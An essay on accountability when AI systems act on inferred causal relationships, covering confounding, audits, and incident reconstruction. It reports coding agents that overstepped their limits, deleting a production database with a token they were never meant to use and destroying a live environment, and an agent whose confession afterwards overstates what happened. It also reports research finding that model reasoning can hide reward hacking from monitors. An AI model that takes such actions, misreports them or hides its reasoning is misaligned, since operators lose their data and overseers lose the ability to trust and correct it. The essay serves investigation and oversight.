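# Accountability for harm by AI systems that act on inferred causal relationships

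## Acting on an inferred cause, and being held to account

Some AI systems decide whom to treat, lend to or contact by estimating the effect of each choice. Each estimate is a causal claim, for example that a certain setting will make a patient use her breathing machine more, or that a certain message will make a member buy. In older software, a person wrote such claims down as rules. A learning system infers them from data, too many for anyone to read through, and acts on them even though no one has approved the specific claim behind a given action.

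When an AI system acts on a cause it has inferred, the action sometimes harms someone or goes against what people value. A hospital's incident team, a regulator, a court or the company's own engineers must then work out what the system took to be the cause, whether it was right, whether its action did the harm, and which people are accountable. A *causal model* describes which variables affect which others, and so what would happen if somebody changed one of them. A system's *causal belief* is whatever its behaviour or inner workings treat as the cause of an outcome; the term doesn't imply that the system is conscious.

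### Observing and intervening

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 mild cases and 500 severe. Its doctors gave a drug to 100 of the mild patients and 400 of the severe ones because they prioritized those who needed it most.

| Patients | With the drug | Deaths | Without the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
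| Severe (500) | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

In both rows above the bottom one, fewer patients die with the drug than without it. The drug looks dangerous in the bottom row, where 25% of the patients who took it died, against 18% of those who did not. These totals are misleading because four fifths of the people who took the drug were severe cases, who die more often regardless of treatment. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables (here, getting the drug and dying) that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other.

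To learn what the drug does, one has to ask what would happen if the hospital gave it to everybody. The 500 mild patients would then die at a rate of 5% and the 500 severe ones at 30%, which makes 175 deaths, or 17.5%. If the hospital gave it to nobody, the rates would be 10% and 50%, and 300 patients would die, or 30%. The usual notation keeps the two questions apart. P(death | drug) is the death rate among patients who happened to get the drug. P(death | do(drug)) is the death rate if somebody sets the drug from outside, for everyone:

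P(death | drug) = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.25

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.175

The two lines differ only in their weights. The top line uses the mix of mild and severe patients that the doctors chose to treat, and the bottom line uses the mix in the whole population.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the do() notation with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. Selecting the days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes also selects certain seasons, but turning it on for ten minutes does not, because the season no longer affects how long it runs. In a diagram of the causes, this removes the arrow from season to sprinkler, just as setting the drug from outside removes the arrow from severity to drug.

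A system that mistook the raw association for a causal effect would withhold the drug. Among 1,000 patients like these, 300 would then die, compared with 215 under the doctors' old habits and 175 if everyone were treated. The system's arithmetic would be correct, and 18% of the untreated patients in the records did die, but that rate would no longer hold once the system decided who went untreated.

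The correction works only if the records include severity and omit no other common cause. If the doctors had judged severity by eye without recording it, no calculation on those records could have recovered the 17.5%. Kaddour and colleagues warn that such assumptions often cannot be tested with the available data. A trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug at random, but trials are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, so many systems learn from records instead.

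Banking has a close parallel. In *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments*, Moral Hernández, Higuera-Cabañes and Ibraín (2026), of the Spanish bank BBVA, consider how much of a defaulted debt a bank should forgive in exchange for immediate repayment. Clients in worse financial health typically get larger reductions, so the raw records could easily make it look as if larger reductions discourage repayment. They tested their method on synthetic data, so this is a foreseeable mistake rather than a reported incident.

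Even without a confounder, an accurate prediction can lead to the wrong action, because predicting an outcome is different from estimating how an action would change it. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment that encouraged over 53,000 college students to renew their financial-aid applications early. In one year, nudging everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a baseline of 37%. If only half the students could be nudged, it was better to target those with middling chances of filing than those least likely to file, and targeting the least likely was in fact detrimental. A model that predicts whether a student will file unprompted does not estimate how much a nudge would change that likelihood. The stakes are higher when the action is coercive. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a risk score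 may be used to recommend supervised release, which can mean either useful services or extra surveillance. The score does not estimate the effect of either.

### Explicit and implicit causal models

Some systems, including LinkedIn's marketing system, estimate the effect of their own actions. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that forecasts each member's chance of making a purchase with the marketing and without it. The difference is the estimated effect. A second program then allocates messages to maximize the total estimated effect within budgets and other limits, and it can withhold a message whenever the estimate is negative. In an eight-week test on live traffic, the new policy raised the main measure of long-term value by 7.2% compared with LinkedIn's existing system, which ranked people by predicted response. The confidence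 interval ran from 0.3% to 14.1%, so the real gain may be slight. Each round of decisions covers tens of millions of users and hundreds of items, so no employee could review the individual causal claims.

Wei and colleagues state their causal model explicitly, including its weak point, the assumption of unconfoundedness. They assume that once the recorded variables are taken into account, nothing else influences both who receives marketing and who buys.

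Spotify's established recommender has an *implicit* causal model, one that exists only as a pattern in what the system does. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a production network trained only on occasions when the app had shown a recommendation. The network predicts whether the user will go on to play the item, and the app recommends items with high scores. No part of the network estimates what the user would have done without the recommendation. By acting on the score, the system behaves as if the recommendation causes the play, which is false for a fan who checks an artist's new releases every week.

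Vlontzos and colleagues then added the missing prediction, which was who would find the item without a recommendation. They trained the model to make it using data from a small fraction of users from whom Spotify already withheld recommendations at random. Withholding recommendations from people predicted to find the item alone cut impressions by 7.1%, with no statistically significant change in how much recommended content people consumed. They infer that about 93% of the original recommendations made a difference. The test does not support so exact a figure, because the size of the cut depends on thresholds that the team chose. It does show that a fair number of the recommendations based on the old score achieved little.

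Had a LinkedIn message caused harm, an investigator could ask for the estimate that triggered it and compare that estimate with an experiment. Spotify's older network had no such estimate, so the investigator would have to infer the causal relationship it acted on from its behaviour or internal workings. Agents built on language models mostly pose this harder task. They can write fluent causal explanations, but no separate component holds the causal model they act on. They may still have one implicitly, since a theorem relevant to outside testing implies that an agent able to adapt well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

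### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In everyday political talk, "accountability" can mean almost anything admirable in an institution. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly, so that an outsider can check whether it exists in a given case. It is a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

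Several things called accountability fail this test. A company that publishes its model's code is being transparent, which may help a forum a great deal, but publication alone does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Consulting the public before launch also fails, because accountability in this sense comes after the conduct. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also separates accountability as a mechanism, which is what an inquiry into harm needs, from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in a conscientious official.

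In the drug example, the hospital might owe an account to a health regulator, and the developer might owe one to the hospital. The system owes no account to anyone, but its logs, and perhaps its statements about its reasons, can serve as evidence for the forum. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes the standard view that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, and warns that talk of handing moral responsibility to a machine gives people a way to avoid their own.

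*Moral responsibility* is being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it may exist without moral fault, as when an employer pays for damage an employee did. A hospital can be accountable and still end up with no blame and nothing to pay. Porter and colleagues add two further senses of "responsible": having caused something, and having duties that go with a role. They find the causal sense so closely associated with blame that an NHS England document on patient-safety investigations advises investigators not to use the word "cause". Porter and colleagues object to this advice, and they seem right. Investigators need to discuss causes to find out how a patient died, and it is better to say plainly that being a cause does not settle who is to blame.

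What else blame requires is the subject of a large philosophical literature, from which Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, takes three usual conditions. Stated informally:

- The *causal condition*: the agent's act caused the outcome.
- The *epistemic condition*: the agent could have foreseen that the act might lead to it. A guest who flips a hotel light switch and sets off a short circuit has caused the short circuit, but could not have known.
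- The *control condition*: the agent had the right sort of control over the act.

These conditions also have formal versions, which become necessary when several causes combine. Even the informal versions are awkward to apply to inferred beliefs. Under the epistemic condition, for example, a developer who trains a system on hospital records can foresee that it will probably pick up some false causal beliefs, but not which ones. It is unclear whether such general foresight is enough for blame, and this is one source of what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The developer in the drug example has a poor excuse, because the tendency for the sickest patients to get the most treatment is about the best-known confounding pattern in medicine.

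How much control people have depends on the system's design. Resmed, which makes breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea, sells software that recommends comfort settings based on estimated effects. According to the summary in the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance letter (FDA, 2025), the recommendations are optional and the software does not adjust the machine itself. A patient or clinician therefore makes the final choice, whereas no person intervenes between LinkedIn's estimate and the message. But a person who can refuse a recommendation but cannot see its basis has fairly little control, and Porter and colleagues note how readily the person nearest to an accident becomes the scapegoat.

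### Why it matters that a rule has an author

In Bovens's account, an actor must justify its conduct as well as explain it, and justification is harder when the conduct rests on an inferred relationship. Suppose a hospital protocol says that patients over eighty should not get the drug. A forum can ask the doctor who wrote it what she was afraid of, which evidence she relied on, and whether she had considered fit eighty-five-year-olds. Her answers may be bad, she may have retired, or the author may be a committee whose members remember the meeting differently. Still, somebody adopted the rule for reasons that the forum can judge.

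If a system has inferred from records that a drug is bad for patients over eighty, there is no person who reached that conclusion and can be asked to justify it. The developer can explain how the system produced the estimate by describing the data, the training procedure and the measure of error. That explanation may or may not justify acting on the estimate.

In Resmed's software for positive airway pressure machines, people made some of the decisions and a model inferred the rest. According to *Personalized comfort settings in positive airway pressure machines* (Nguyen, Jayawardane and colleagues, 2026), people drew the diagram of what affects what. Clinicians and data scientists picked the nine combinations of settings that the model could choose from, and the developers picked the goal, which was use of the machine for at least four hours on 70% of nights over a 30-day period. A causal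 forest, a method that searches for groups of patients who respond differently, then estimated from observational records which settings suit which patients. Nobody decided that a younger patient with mild apnoea and low pressure should have the weakest pressure relief. Nguyen and colleagues explain this recommendation by saying that low pressure needs little smoothing, which is a sensible clinical reading of the output, but the forest derived it only from patterns of use.

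A developer can give a forum a set of tests in place of an author's reasons, but somebody has to judge how much the tests show. Nguyen and colleagues added a randomly generated variable to their analysis, found the estimated effect unchanged, and took this to suggest that unmeasured confounding was an unlikely explanation. This inference is weak because the added variable, as Moral Hernández and colleagues describe the same test, has no connection with either treatment or outcome, so the result is little evidence about a hidden factor connected with both. To assess such a factor, Moral Hernández and colleagues use the E-value, the minimum strength a hidden confounder would need to cancel the effect. Resmed's main comparison with default settings gives an E-value of about 1.2 for adherence, on a scale where 1 means that no confounding is needed. A fairly modest hidden difference between the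 groups could therefore cancel the effect, for instance if the patients with non-default settings also had more attentive clinicians.

The forum still has people to question. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Treatment-DML*, tested a lending system on a live loan platform of the Chinese company Didi. The designers required that predicted risk never fall as the credit limit rises, so people chose the direction of that effect, and only its steepness for a given borrower comes from data. They also write that lenders set past terms partly on signs of creditworthiness missing from the data, but their mathematics assumes that the recorded features capture everything relevant. A borrower harmed by a bad estimate could ask why the designers thought that assumption safe and who agreed to lend based on it, even though she could not ask anyone why the system produced that estimate for her.

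### The order of an inquiry

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". When a system acts on an inferred causal model, this requires establishing both what the system treated as a cause and what actually caused the harm. It helps to take the steps in order, because nobody can say whether a developer should have foreseen a false causal inference until it is clear that the system made one. For the patient who died without the drug, the steps are as follows.

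1. What happened? The inquiry needs the inputs the system had, the output it gave, and who saw that output before the patient went untreated.
2. What did the system take to be the cause? It may have treated the drug as deadly, or it may have been reacting to something that goes along with the drug, such as the ward.
3. Was the belief at fault, or the goal? A system with a perfectly accurate view of the drug, whose designers had rewarded it for saving money, would leave the same trail of untreated patients. Better data would cure the false belief and do nothing about the goal.
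4. What caused the harm? Of 100 severe patients without the drug 50 die, but 30 of 100 die with it, so a death after the system withheld the drug is not yet a death because it did.
5. Who is responsible? Here the three conditions apply to each person in turn, from those who chose the training data to the doctor on the ward.
6. Who is liable? The answer depends on the law of the place and on what the injured side can prove, and where the law does not require fault a court may get here without settling the fifth question at all.

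## Reconstructing the decision from records and the system's own explanation

An inquiry begins by establishing what the system did, what information it had at the time, and its apparent reason. Many of the systems involved in incidents are agents, which carry out a task by sending commands to other software. That software usually records the commands it receives. The agent also produces text about its actions, both while it works and when somebody questions it later. This text is less trustworthy than the records and may be wrong, but it often states the agent's causal beliefs outright, which the records rarely reveal.

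### What each kind of evidence can prove

Evidence is stronger if it comes from a source other than the system, and if it was recorded before anyone knew the outcome. By these two criteria, the usual kinds of evidence rank as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs kept by the software that received the commands | Which commands ran, when, and with whose credentials | Why they ran, and sometimes whether a person or an agent sent them |
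| Inputs: instructions, files and replies from other software | What the system could have known, and any false information it had | Which of the inputs affected the action |
| Permissions | What the system was able to do, and who made it able | Why it used that ability |
| Reasoning written before the act | A plan or belief stated before the outcome was known | Whether that belief drove the act |
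| Explanations given afterwards | Little alone, but they suggest what to look for in the other records | Whether the explanation is true |

Which record is the best evidence depends on the question. An action log is the best evidence of what happened, but even a complete log may not show why the system acted. Reasoning the system wrote before acting is generally weaker evidence, but it is often the best available on what the system believed about cause and effect.

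A system's inputs can sometimes explain its false belief by themselves. Fortune (2026) linked one failure of Amazon's retail website to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. A copy of the wiki page from that day would show where the mistake came from, without anyone having to ask the agent. If someone had since corrected the page without keeping the old version, the agent would appear to have made up the advice.

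Reports that people write after an incident need the same care. Fortune (2026) later reported that an internal Amazon document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Fortune, citing CNBC, also reported that the reference was deleted before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The deletion may have corrected an error or removed an awkward finding. To tell which, an investigator would need the earlier draft and the evidence its writers used.

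### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, which was hosted by Railway. About thirty hours later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

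The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used this token to send a single request to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and according to Railway's documentation, deleting a volume also deletes its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds. The newest backup he could use was three months old. When people arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were.

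A trade report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane posted on the 25th that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, so the right date is Friday the 24th.

The assessment of the harm also changed as more evidence came in. Crane at first believed that the recent data was gone. Railway then recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface. An inquiry that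 relied on Crane's first post would have mistaken a disruption of a few days for a permanent loss.

Much of the case can be established without the agent's own account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about much else, but they reproduce the same request, down to the first characters of the volume's identifier. Both say that the request included a valid token and that Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, carried it out immediately. A person who made the same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but its permissions covered everything in the account.

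Railway's log shows only that someone or something with the token sent the request. Abdelwahab writes that the API carried out the request just as it would have carried out one from a person's command line or an automated build script. Linking the request to the agent therefore requires a second record, either Cursor's session history or the activity log of the developer's computer. This limit would matter more if anyone disputed the facts.

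### What the agent wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". This is a causal belief that, in the notation introduced earlier, do(delete this volume) would change staging and leave production as it was. The belief was false and would explain the disaster, but the only evidence that the agent held it is text the agent wrote after the deletion.

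The request also fits several other explanations. The agent may have had no expectation about production. It may have expected that someone could undo the deletion, as they can in the dashboard. Or it may have registered that the volume served production and deleted it anyway to clear the error. Clearer labels on volumes would help prevent a mistake about scope, but they would not stop an agent that already knew the volume served production.

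Some of the agent's statements can be checked against records. It wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether environments shared the volume, and a record of the session would show whether it had opened the relevant pages or run the relevant command. It also wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, which the user's instructions can confirm. But it overstated its violation of a rule it quoted. The rule forbids destructive "git commands" (git is a program that tracks versions of code), and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent went against the rule's evident purpose but not its wording. Crane nevertheless presents the explanation as an admission that the agent violated every safety rule it had.

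This overstatement is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the explanation. A language model answers questions about an earlier step largely from the text of the session, which by then included the rules, the outcome and the owner's question. From that text, a model could write a convincing list of violations whatever had caused the deletion. The explanation is best treated as one interpretation of the log, by a system that may have little information about what happened beyond the log itself.

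Knowing how the agent got the volume's identifier would help to test its explanation. The guess is believable if the identifier came from a list of staging volumes, but much less so if it came from a file marked "production". Crane's post reproduces the request and the later explanation, but none of what the agent read or wrote between the credential error and the request.

Abdelwahab similarly writes that agents often do not distinguish production from staging or have a wrong model of the difference. He is generalizing about agents, works for a company whose safeguards were under criticism, and gives no evidence about what this agent believed. Jacobs's retelling, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, confuses the record further by attributing the agent's words about guessing to Crane, so that the owner appears to be confessing.

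### How the blame spread

Crane calls the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He says Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, but they did not work. He adds that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in one of its restrictions, after an agent deleted files despite being told to stop. He complains that Railway let a single request delete live data without confirmation, stored the backups in the same volume as the data, and let the token do far more than the job he had created it for. He postpones the question of whether Anthropic is responsible for the model.

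According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, and many users on X thought PocketOS was at least as much to blame for giving an agent such critical work. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says that the right one existed. Both statements can be partly true, since a token limited to one environment could still permit deletion within it. The record of the token's creation and the screen used to create it, as it looked that day, would show what choice Crane had. Abdelwahab concedes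 that the screen did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. This concession counts against his own company, so it deserves more weight than his defence of the company.

Railway seems to have had an earlier warning as well. Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* concerns a volume that a customer lost on 13 April. In it, an employee explains that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour recovery window applies only to the dashboard, and quotes documentation to that effect. The thread is evidence for both sides, because it shows that Railway knew of the gap and had told customers about it. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours, and gave the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason.

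Any one of several changes would have prevented most of the harm: a token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion, a recent backup that PocketOS could reach, or an agent that stopped to ask. Investigators can establish each of these counterfactuals fairly well from the records, but the records don't show which failure deserves the most blame. There are formal tools for grading each party's causal contribution, but using them requires establishing the facts first.

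### The Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how the choice of a cause can determine who is held responsible. In mid-December 2025, a service customers use to track their cloud spending failed in one region of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the newspaper's report, Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". In a public rebuttal, Amazon called the event user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

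The two accounts are compatible as descriptions of what happened. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees do not deny that its permissions were too broad. The accounts differ in which change to the events they consider. Amazon's considers narrower permissions, under which the deletion would have failed no matter who attempted it. The employees' considers an engineer working with the same permissions, who could have deleted the environment, though nothing suggests the engineer would have chosen to. Gizmodo made much the same point in reply to Amazon, arguing that a person could have made this error but an AI agent did.

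If Amazon's explanation is accepted, responsibility would fall on the engineer, who Amazon said had "broader permissions than expected", and on whoever configured the role. Under the employees' explanation, it would fall on the people who built Kiro and the managers who let it work on live systems unattended. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that management had also encouraged employees to use the tool, with a target of 80% weekly use.

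The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. If so, "user error" is an incomplete explanation, because an individual engineer does not usually set the approval rules. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This change shows that someone above the engineer could have prevented the outage, though it is not necessarily an admission of fault.

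The missing log of Kiro's authorization requests would help considerably in deciding between the accounts. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. The log would show whether it did so that day and, if it did, who approved the deletion and what information the request contained. An engineer who approved a clear request to delete a live environment made an error in the ordinary sense. If an earlier setting had switched the requests off, the person who chose that setting has more to explain.

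The phrase "delete and recreate the environment" is uncertain evidence. It came from anonymous sources, and none of the accounts makes clear whether Kiro wrote it before acting or an employee used it afterwards to describe what Kiro did. It would be evidence of a plan only if Kiro wrote it before acting. The parties also disagree about how many incidents there were. The Financial Times reported a second one, Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

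### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text avoids one weakness of the PocketOS explanation, since the model produces it before anything has gone wrong. But it may not be *faithful*, meaning it may omit what influenced the result.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing something that may influence its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Both models mentioned the hint well under half the time. When they left it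 out, anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen an argument from the subject matter and missed the actual cause.

Those models are now old, and a hint in a quiz is a small influence that a model can use without any working. More recent evidence concerns how training can make reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which a penalty for reward hacking had reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

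An investigator who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving, when its behaviour was getting worse. In a similar run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the earlier decline. This is one small run, and the rates may not hold for other models.

Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning text. Cheng cites CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability, and reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. The ability to shape reasoning text doesn't prove that a model used it, but someone investigating an incident from that period could easily have trusted the text too much.

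### When the reasoning is still good evidence

At the end of Google's run, the reasoning still included mentions of nearly two thirds of the hacks. That makes it useful to an investigator, provided that they treat a mention differently from the lack of one.

Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that an agent took a shortcut and that it did not, and then finds no shortcut in its reasoning. Suppose also that agents which take no shortcut never mention taking one. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, the probability that the agent took one falls from 50% to about 10%:

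P(shortcut | no mention) = (0.5 × 0.112) / (0.5 × 0.112 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.10

If 36.4% of shortcuts go unmentioned, an explanation that doesn't mention the shortcut lowers the probability that the system took it only to about 27%. If 75% go unmentioned, the probability would fall only to 43%, and the omission would be almost useless as evidence. Under the same assumptions, a mention proves that the system took the shortcut at any of these rates. In real cases a mention is weaker evidence, because a model may consider a shortcut and then not take it, but it still gives the investigator something definite to look for in the logs.

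The text is more credible when the logs confirm its details. If an agent writes that a volume belongs to staging, and the log shows that it had just requested a list of staging volumes, the two records support each other. The text is also more credible when the task was too long for the model to complete without writing down intermediate steps, because then the text is part of how the model does the work. An agent that has to find a token, identify a volume and compose a request will probably leave traces of that plan. It is less likely to write down an assumption it never examined, such as that the volume belongs to staging, which is the sort of belief at issue in the PocketOS case.

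The last is that training did not reward or penalize the reasoning for how it looked. Usually only the developer can say whether this is true, and a forum should ask. Google's example shows that the answer can matter and that a developer can find it.

### What should have been recorded

For the PocketOS deletion, the following records would have answered most of the questions that Crane's post and Railway's reply leave open:

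- The whole session up to the request, with times: the user's instructions, every file the agent opened, every reply it received from other software, and any reasoning it wrote. This would show where the volume's identifier came from.
- The exact model version, settings and rules in force. Without them nobody can later rerun the same situation to see whether the agent does it again.
- The token's history, including who created it, for what purpose, and what other choices the screen offered.
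- Which requests for approval the agent made, what they told the person, and how the person answered. For the Kiro outage this may be the most important item.
- A separate identity for the agent. If it works under an engineer's credentials, the log may name only the engineer, and the incident will look like user error from the start.

Some laws already require certain companies to keep logs, but an agent whose token gives it access to every volume in an account could delete a log stored on one of them as easily as it deleted the database. The records therefore need to be stored somewhere the agent's credentials don't give it access. Drafts of the internal report need similar protection because people can edit them.

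None of this would record the agent's causal belief directly, but a small change to the deletion command might. Crane proposes that destructive commands require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name. Before running a deletion, Railway could also require the caller to state which environment it will affect and whether anyone can undo it. If an agent answered "staging" for a volume attached to production, the software could refuse the request. The log would then contain the false belief in the agent's own words, recorded before the harm, although an investigator would still have to test whether the agent acted on it.

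## Testing from outside what the system takes to be the cause

An auditor who can run a system, or a copy of it, can test which inferred causal relationships it acts on by changing the conditions and watching what it does. This is often the only check available, because developers may not let outsiders examine a model's internals, and interpreting those is hard.

Suppose the system in the drug example withholds the drug mostly from patients on ward 4. It may treat the ward as a cause of death, for example because it inferred that poor monitoring there makes the drug riskier, or only as a sign that a patient is severely ill. The hospital might not be able to tell which from its logs, even if it kept perfect logs for years.

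### Two causal models that fit the same records

Suppose two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, are each 1 in half the records and agree in 80% of them. Out of 1,000 records, both are 1 in 400, both are 0 in 400, and they differ in 200. X could be a coin toss that Y copies 80% of the time, or Y could be the coin toss and X the copy. Both explanations fit these records equally well, and a million more records would not favour either.

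They differ once somebody sets X from outside. If X causes Y, then Y still follows it four times in five. If Y causes X, then forcing X to 1 does nothing to Y, which remains a coin toss:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.8 if X causes Y

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 if Y causes X

A hidden common cause of both would also give 0.5.

The problem grows with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 causal diagrams without loops, which fall into 11 groups. Within a group, every diagram fits the same observational data equally well. For example, reversing the arrow from season to sprinkler in the lawn-sprinkler diagram that Kaddour and colleagues use would produce a diagram that fits any set of records just as well, even though sprinklers do not affect the season. Extra assumptions can sometimes distinguish between such diagrams, and so can an experiment.

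A system that learned only from records may have had no way to tell whether X causes Y or is a symptom of it. An auditor who reads the system's logs has the same trouble telling which of the two the system's outputs are based on, because either one can lead to identical outputs as long as conditions don't change.

### Changing one input and comparing matched cases

The simplest experiment is to change one input, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. This intervenes on the system directly, so a change in the output is reliable evidence that the input has an effect. If changing "ward 4" to "ward 5" turns a refusal into a prescription, the ward affects the decision.

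The result doesn't show that the system takes the ward to be a cause of anything in the world. A doctor responds to a thermometer without believing that thermometers cause fever. In the X–Y case, a system that predicts Y from X will answer 0.8 when it sees X=1 and 0.2 when it sees X=0, whichever variable it takes to be the cause. To find out which one it takes to be the cause, the auditor has to specify that somebody set X to 1 from outside. A system that takes X to be the cause should stay at 0.8, and one that takes it to be a symptom should move to 0.5. An auditor can give this information to a language-model agent in a sentence. Many older scoring systems have no input for it, so they respond to a value that somebody set exactly as they would to one that arose by itself.

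A negative result is less reliable than a positive one. Suppose the system withholds the drug if the patient is on ward 4 or has a severity score above 8. If a patient meets both conditions, changing only one doesn't change the decision, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Changing inputs two at a time would catch this, but 50 inputs make 1,225 pairs. Some changes also produce impossible patients, such as a newborn with thirty years of smoking, and the system's decisions about them reveal little about how it treats real ones.

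Matched pairs avoid that last problem. The auditor searches the logs for two real cases that are alike in every recorded respect but one. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow over a billion combinations, so even a large hospital may have few exact matches in its records, and with near matches the remaining differences may explain any gap in the system's decisions. An auditor can instead write the pairs, for instance by submitting the same loan application under two names. But a name also hints at age, religion and class, and the system may be responding to any of them. A consistent gap between such pairs is good evidence of unequal treatment, which may be all that a discrimination regulator needs, but it doesn't show what the system inferred from the name.

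### What feature-importance scores measure

Developers often give auditors a chart of feature-importance scores. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, takes the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is the change in the output when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

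If a model predicts the probability of Y from X alone, and its average output is 0.5 but its output for a case with X=1 is 0.8, SHAP attributes the whole difference, +0.3, to X. The score correctly describes the model whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If Y causes X, a hospital that mistook the score for the effect of X on Y would set X to 1, expect Y to become 30 percentage points more likely, and see no change in Y.

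SHAP scores are also harder to interpret when inputs overlap. Suppose the model has a second input that is an exact copy of X but doesn't use it. One version of SHAP fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, and it gives X 0.3 and the copy nothing. Another version fills them in based on the known inputs, and it gives each 0.15. An auditor who wants to know which input the model uses needs the first version, so a chart that doesn't name the version is of limited use.

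The scores are still an easy way to choose experiments. A high score on an input that should be irrelevant is a good reason to vary that input next.

### When more information leads to the wrong cause

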